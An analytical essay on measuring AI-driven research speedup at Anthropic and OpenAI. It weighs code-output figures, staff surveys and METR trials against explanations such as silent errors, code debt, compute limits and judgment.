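In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question concerned the kinds of projects respondents would have worked on anyway, so the answers should exclude most of the code that people write only because it has become easy to produce. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

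Anthropic's estimates of overall progress are lower still. Thomas Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, quotes the April system card for Mythos Preview, which put the effect of AI "well short of" a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. In August, Anthropic said its research was significantly faster but still didn't believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Kwa also gives the code figures by quarter, which allows a fairer comparison with the March poll.

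| Measure at Anthropic | Period | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per person | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5 |
| Code merged per person | First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 |
| Output, median staff estimate | March 2026 | about 4 |
| Overall pace of AI progress | April and August 2026 | below 2 |
| Code merged per person | Second quarter of 2026 | 8 |
| Code per engineer | Third quarter of 2026 | over 45 |

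In the first quarter, code had risen almost sixfold, staff thought their output had risen about fourfold, and overall progress had less than doubled. People worried about silent errors would expect this kind of lag. But most of the lag is between staff output and overall progress, which also depends on computing power.

The jump from 8 to 45 suggests that lines of code are becoming a worse measure. Unless the filing counts code differently, engineers would have had to review more than five times as much code as in the previous quarter. They probably read a smaller share of it instead.

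Anthropic has since begun to publish the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports as 26%. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's part on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. The 26% figure is for August, up from less than 1% in February, and Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work. Because the ratings describe who did the work, a task that Claude led to a wrong answer would count as much as one it got right.

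Anthropic's success rates have a similar weakness. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judges whether each session succeeded, looking for clear success without corrections from the user. If neither the user nor the judge notices a mistake, the session counts as a success.

An Anthropic project on weak-to-strong generalization, the subject of the earlier scoring-bug example, shows how much a score can overstate progress. Two researchers closed 23% of the performance gap in about a week. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so it was less useful to Anthropic than the 97% score would suggest, even if the code had no bugs.

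OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor in its research organization. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record that month, though the company's computing power had also grown a lot. OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to keep up with these measures. In over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had to intervene at least once.

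Agents have needed less help since then. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. Researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better models may not explain the whole rise.

### From eight times the code to a speedup above two

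Kwa, who works at METR, tried to work out how much an eightfold rise in code should speed up a researcher. The derivation treats research as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. A standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function, combines them like this:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and admits to substantial uncertainty about it. He then assumes that AI helps only with coding, so the amount of other work stays the same. If code rises eightfold, output rises by a factor of

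8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

This version of the formula has researchers spend half their time coding both before and after AI. But they might spend less time coding, because their other work now limits their progress, or more, because coding has become so productive. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which is low when two inputs are useful only together and high when one can replace the other. Kwa repeats the calculation for a range of elasticities.

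| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The answer is nearly the same whether coding became 23 times faster or only 4.8 times faster. With the larger speedup, researchers could have produced eight times the code in a small part of the week and used the rest for other work. With the smaller one, they must have spent most of the week coding, presumably because the extra code was worth it. These two effects nearly cancel when the amount of code rises by a factor of about e², or 7.4, which is close to the eightfold increase here.

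They don't cancel for the third quarter's figure. With 45 times the code, the same equations give a speedup of 3.7 at an elasticity of 0.5, 6.7 at 1 and 12.2 at 2. Even if every line were as good as before, we could infer much less about research from the newest figure than from the older one.

Kwa also tries assuming that AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, which lowers his estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66. His overall guess is about 2.5. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

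All of these numbers assume that a line of code in 2026 has the same quality, and does as much, as a line written before 2025. That is exactly what people who worry about the merge gap deny. It is easy to rerun the simple version with a discount:

speedup = √(8 × value of a new line ÷ value of an old line)

The speedup falls to 2 when a new line is worth half as much as an old one.

| Assumption about new code | Equivalent rise in code | Researcher speedup |
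|---|---|---|
| As good as old code, line for line | 8 | 2.83 |
| 1.83 times as many lines for the same function | 4.4 | 2.09 |
| 1.5 times as many lines, and half of the functions useless | 2.7 | 1.63 |

The 1.83 is Kwa's rough estimate, based on 10 developers in METR's 2025 trial who wrote more lines when they could use AI. The plausible range was 1.22 to 2.57. Applied to the version that separates important from unimportant code, it gives a speedup of 1.84 to 2.08. SlopCodeBench counted 44% of agents' code and 19% of people's as wasteful or duplicated, which would put the factor nearer 1.4. Kwa doubts that the factor is much above 2, because AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output was only 2.5 times the old level, and newer models don't seem much wordier. The last row of the table is invented, but two moderate discounts are enough to bring the speedup well below 2.

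Silent errors need a different discount. Suppose 90% of results used to be valid and now only 60% are. If a wrong result wasted nothing but the code, the useful rise in code would be 8 × 60 ÷ 90, or 5.3, and the speedup would be 2.31. But a wrong experiment also wastes the planning, the analysis and the writing, so the discount applies to the whole output:

2.83 × 60 ÷ 90 ≈ 1.89

Bloat has to halve the value of each line to push the speedup below 2, but errors only have to lower the share of valid results by 29%, for example from 90% to 64%.

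### What surveys and trials add

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. It asked how much AI increased their speed and, separately, the value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on how METR worded the value question.

METR expected this difference, because AI changes which tasks people choose. Suppose a researcher spends six hours on core work that would have taken nine without AI, then two hours on a dashboard that would have taken 40. The day's tasks would have taken 49 hours without AI, so the researcher seems to be 6.1 times as fast. But if the dashboard is worth only two hours of core work done without AI, the researcher produced 11 hours' worth of value in eight hours, about 1.4 times as much as without AI.

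Nothing in this example is untidy or wrong. The researcher wrote a lot of good code that didn't matter much.

The survey is weak evidence about the true gains. METR recruited people partly through its own networks, and only about 2% of those it emailed replied. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew that developers in an earlier METR study had overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of at least 10 times on two or more value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

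That earlier study was a randomized trial, so it didn't rely on people's impressions. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. From February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

METR (2026) repeated the trial from August 2025 with newer tools and with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers (from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). These are speedups of about 1.2x and 1.04x, but METR doesn't trust the figures. Between 30% and 50% of developers held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several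 agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. METR thinks the true speedup is probably higher than it measured.

Both trials count the time developers spent cleaning up AI code until they were satisfied with it. This makes them better evidence on maintainability than lines of code, at least for established projects. The time spent dealing with untidy code could explain the 2025 slowdown in these projects, but so could slow tools or poor prompting. Neither trial measures how often the finished code was wrong, and some developers in the second one said quality differed depending on whether they could use AI.

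### Hours per valid result

A small model helps to compare the two problems directly. It counts the hours of a researcher's time behind each result that turns out to be right:

hours per valid result = (building + checking + maintenance) ÷ share of results that are valid

Suppose a researcher working without AI needs 12 hours for an experiment and gets it right 90% of the time. With an agent, building and checking the experiment take three hours. The rest of the table varies either the maintenance or the share of valid results.

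| | Hours per experiment | Share valid | Hours per valid result | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 12 | 90% | 13.3 | 1.0 |
| Agent, equally reliable | 3 | 90% | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Agent, more silent errors | 3 | 60% | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Agent, half an hour of extra maintenance | 3.5 | 90% | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Agent, five hours of extra maintenance | 8 | 90% | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| Agent, five hours of maintenance and more errors | 8 | 60% | 13.3 | 1.0 |

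Silent errors do more damage than messy code unless people keep the code and have to go on working on it. The two do equal damage at 1.5 hours of maintenance per result, which is nine edits at the 10 minutes per edit assumed earlier. Most experiment scripts will get fewer edits than that.

Shared infrastructure gets far more edits, but the time lost to messiness is spread over many experiments. In the earlier example, messiness in the library wasted 50 hours over 300 edits. If the library supports 100 experiments, that is only half an hour per experiment. The five-hour case requires a library that is both messy and little used, or one in much worse shape. Wider use doesn't reduce the harm from a silent error in the same library, since the error can spoil every experiment that depends on the faulty part.

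The 60% figure is pessimistic for supervised work. At 80%, the agent would still be 3.6 times as fast, which is a smaller loss of speed than half an hour of maintenance would cause.

But the formula also underestimates the harm from errors, because it assumes that a wrong result wastes only the time spent producing it. That is true if someone discards the result immediately. Suppose instead that people spend eight hours following up each wrong result before discovering the mistake. The researcher without AI then needs (12 + 0.1 × 8) ÷ 0.9, or 14.2 hours per valid result, and the agent at 60% needs (3 + 0.4 × 8) ÷ 0.6, or 10.3. The speedup falls from 2.7 to 1.4. It could disappear if follow-up took more resources, such as a large training run to test a spurious win.

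Whether extra checking is worthwhile also depends on how much follow-up work mistakes cause. Under the simple formula, if two more hours of checking raised the valid share from 60% to 80%, the speedup would fall from 2.7 to 2.1. But if each undetected mistake adds eight hours of follow-up work, the same checking raises the speedup from 1.4 to 1.7. So a team that ignores this later work will check too little, because less checking will look faster.

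### Compute, judgment and low-value work

Silent errors could explain the whole lag only if more than half of agents' results were invalid. For eight times as much code to yield only twice as many valid results, the share of valid results would have to fall from 90% to 22.5%. With the fourfold output that staff estimate, it would have to fall to 45%. The rough guess from AI-run experiments was that 5% to 25% of the experiments agents run alone contain a coding mistake that changes the result. Poor designs and wrong conclusions add to this, but Anthropic's researchers catch some mistakes. Something else must therefore account for much of the lag.

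Computing power is a strong candidate for the gap between staff output and overall progress. A researcher who writes experiments four times as fast still has to wait for the same GPUs. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of how progress depends on the two:

speedup of research and development = (labor speedup)^0.55 × (compute growth)^0.45

With no extra compute, a labor speedup of 2.83 gives an overall speedup of 1.77, and the staff estimate of 4 gives 2.14. The overall speedup reaches 2 only when labor is about 3.5 times as fast. Since Anthropic thinks 4 is somewhat too high, its staff estimate can be consistent with its statement that progress has less than doubled, even if there are no silent errors. But the exponents are one person's estimate, and slightly different ones would allow a moderate error rate.

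To keep frontier coding agents, the median researcher at OpenAI would accept losing 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its people, according to EconoTimes. By Greenblatt's formula, losing 30% of compute would slow progress by a factor of 1.17, and losing 40% of the labor by a factor of 1.32. If the researchers would give up no more than that, they think agents speed up their team's progress by a factor well under 2. The 1.32 is probably too high, because extra people help less than the same people working faster. Answers to hypothetical questions are also unreliable, but these respondents had strong reasons to value the tools highly.

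Judgment could also limit the speedup. If researchers spend half their time deciding what to try and what the results mean, and AI doesn't help with that half, even instant coding can only double their speed. Kwa objects that code output could then only have doubled too, because researchers would have no use for more. This is a good objection if researchers write code only when their research needs it. But if some of the new code is for extras such as dashboards, code output could more than double even if judgment strictly limits research speed.

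Evidence on agents' judgment is mixed. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked it for a next step. A Claude judge that could see how the session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. At OpenAI, high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what agents write. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, uses AI for experiments that once took him a week to code but doesn't trust it with complex design, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*.

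However, the judgment explanation partly overlaps with the silent-error explanation. Anthropic includes "which results to trust" in judgment, and says that human code review has already become a bottleneck. People review code and question results largely because the work may be wrong in ways that tests don't show. Silent errors could therefore keep a company's speedup modest even if its researchers caught every mistake, because checking takes time.

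Low-value work explains the gap between code and output better than either view does. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic cites them as work that wouldn't otherwise have happened, so nobody had thought them worth four years of an engineer's time.

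The same lag exists outside AI research. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI increased lines of code more than tenfold, but the number of software releases far less. Ordinary software has tests, and users who complain when it breaks, so undetected experimental errors are unlikely to be the main reason for the lag there. Verbose code, extra features and slow human decisions would all produce this pattern, and so could messy code that takes long to prepare for release.

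So far there is little sign that maintenance work is slowing AI companies down. Anthropic's code output has kept rising, and OpenAI's agents succeed more often than they did in March. But duplicated functions and repairs also add to code output, and better models could raise success rates even if the codebase is getting worse. At OpenAI, agents' unaided success rate was only 25% for writing code that runs and serves models, compared with 79% for monitoring training runs. Code debt may partly explain the gap, since serving code is shared infrastructure, but serving code is also hard to write. AI has written most of the code at these companies for only about a year, which is too short to rule out maintenance problems that build up slowly.

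### Measurements that could separate the explanations

The published figures fit research progress lagging far behind code output, which counts against the idea that research output rises almost as fast as code. They don't show how much of the lag comes from silent errors. Each explanation for the lag predicts a different result that companies could measure.

| Explanation | What to look for |
|---|---|
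| Code debt | Similar changes to shared infrastructure take longer as the share of agent-written code grows |
| Silent errors | Many accepted results fail when someone else rewrites the experiment |
| Compute | The lag is small in research that needs few GPUs |
| Judgment | The lag is small when someone supplies a good idea and a clear plan |
| Low-value work | People report much larger gains in speed than in value |

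Only the last of these has much direct evidence, which comes from METR's survey. Many of the others need data from inside AI companies. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note that there is little data on how often errors introduced by AI escape human review. They propose 14 measures for companies to track. Recording how compute is divided is relatively easy, and recording how researchers spend their time takes somewhat more work. Checking afterwards which mistakes got past reviewers is the most laborious of the oversight measures. Companies will therefore probably learn about compute and judgment well before they learn how many of their results are wrong.

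Randomized trials could help if everyone did the same task, so that nobody could switch to easier or less valuable work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind, in which participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Speed is easy to measure, so this task is better suited to comparing how much the models help than to finding silent errors. A trial to find silent errors would give participants an experiment whose answer the organizers already know, and count how many confidently report a wrong answer.
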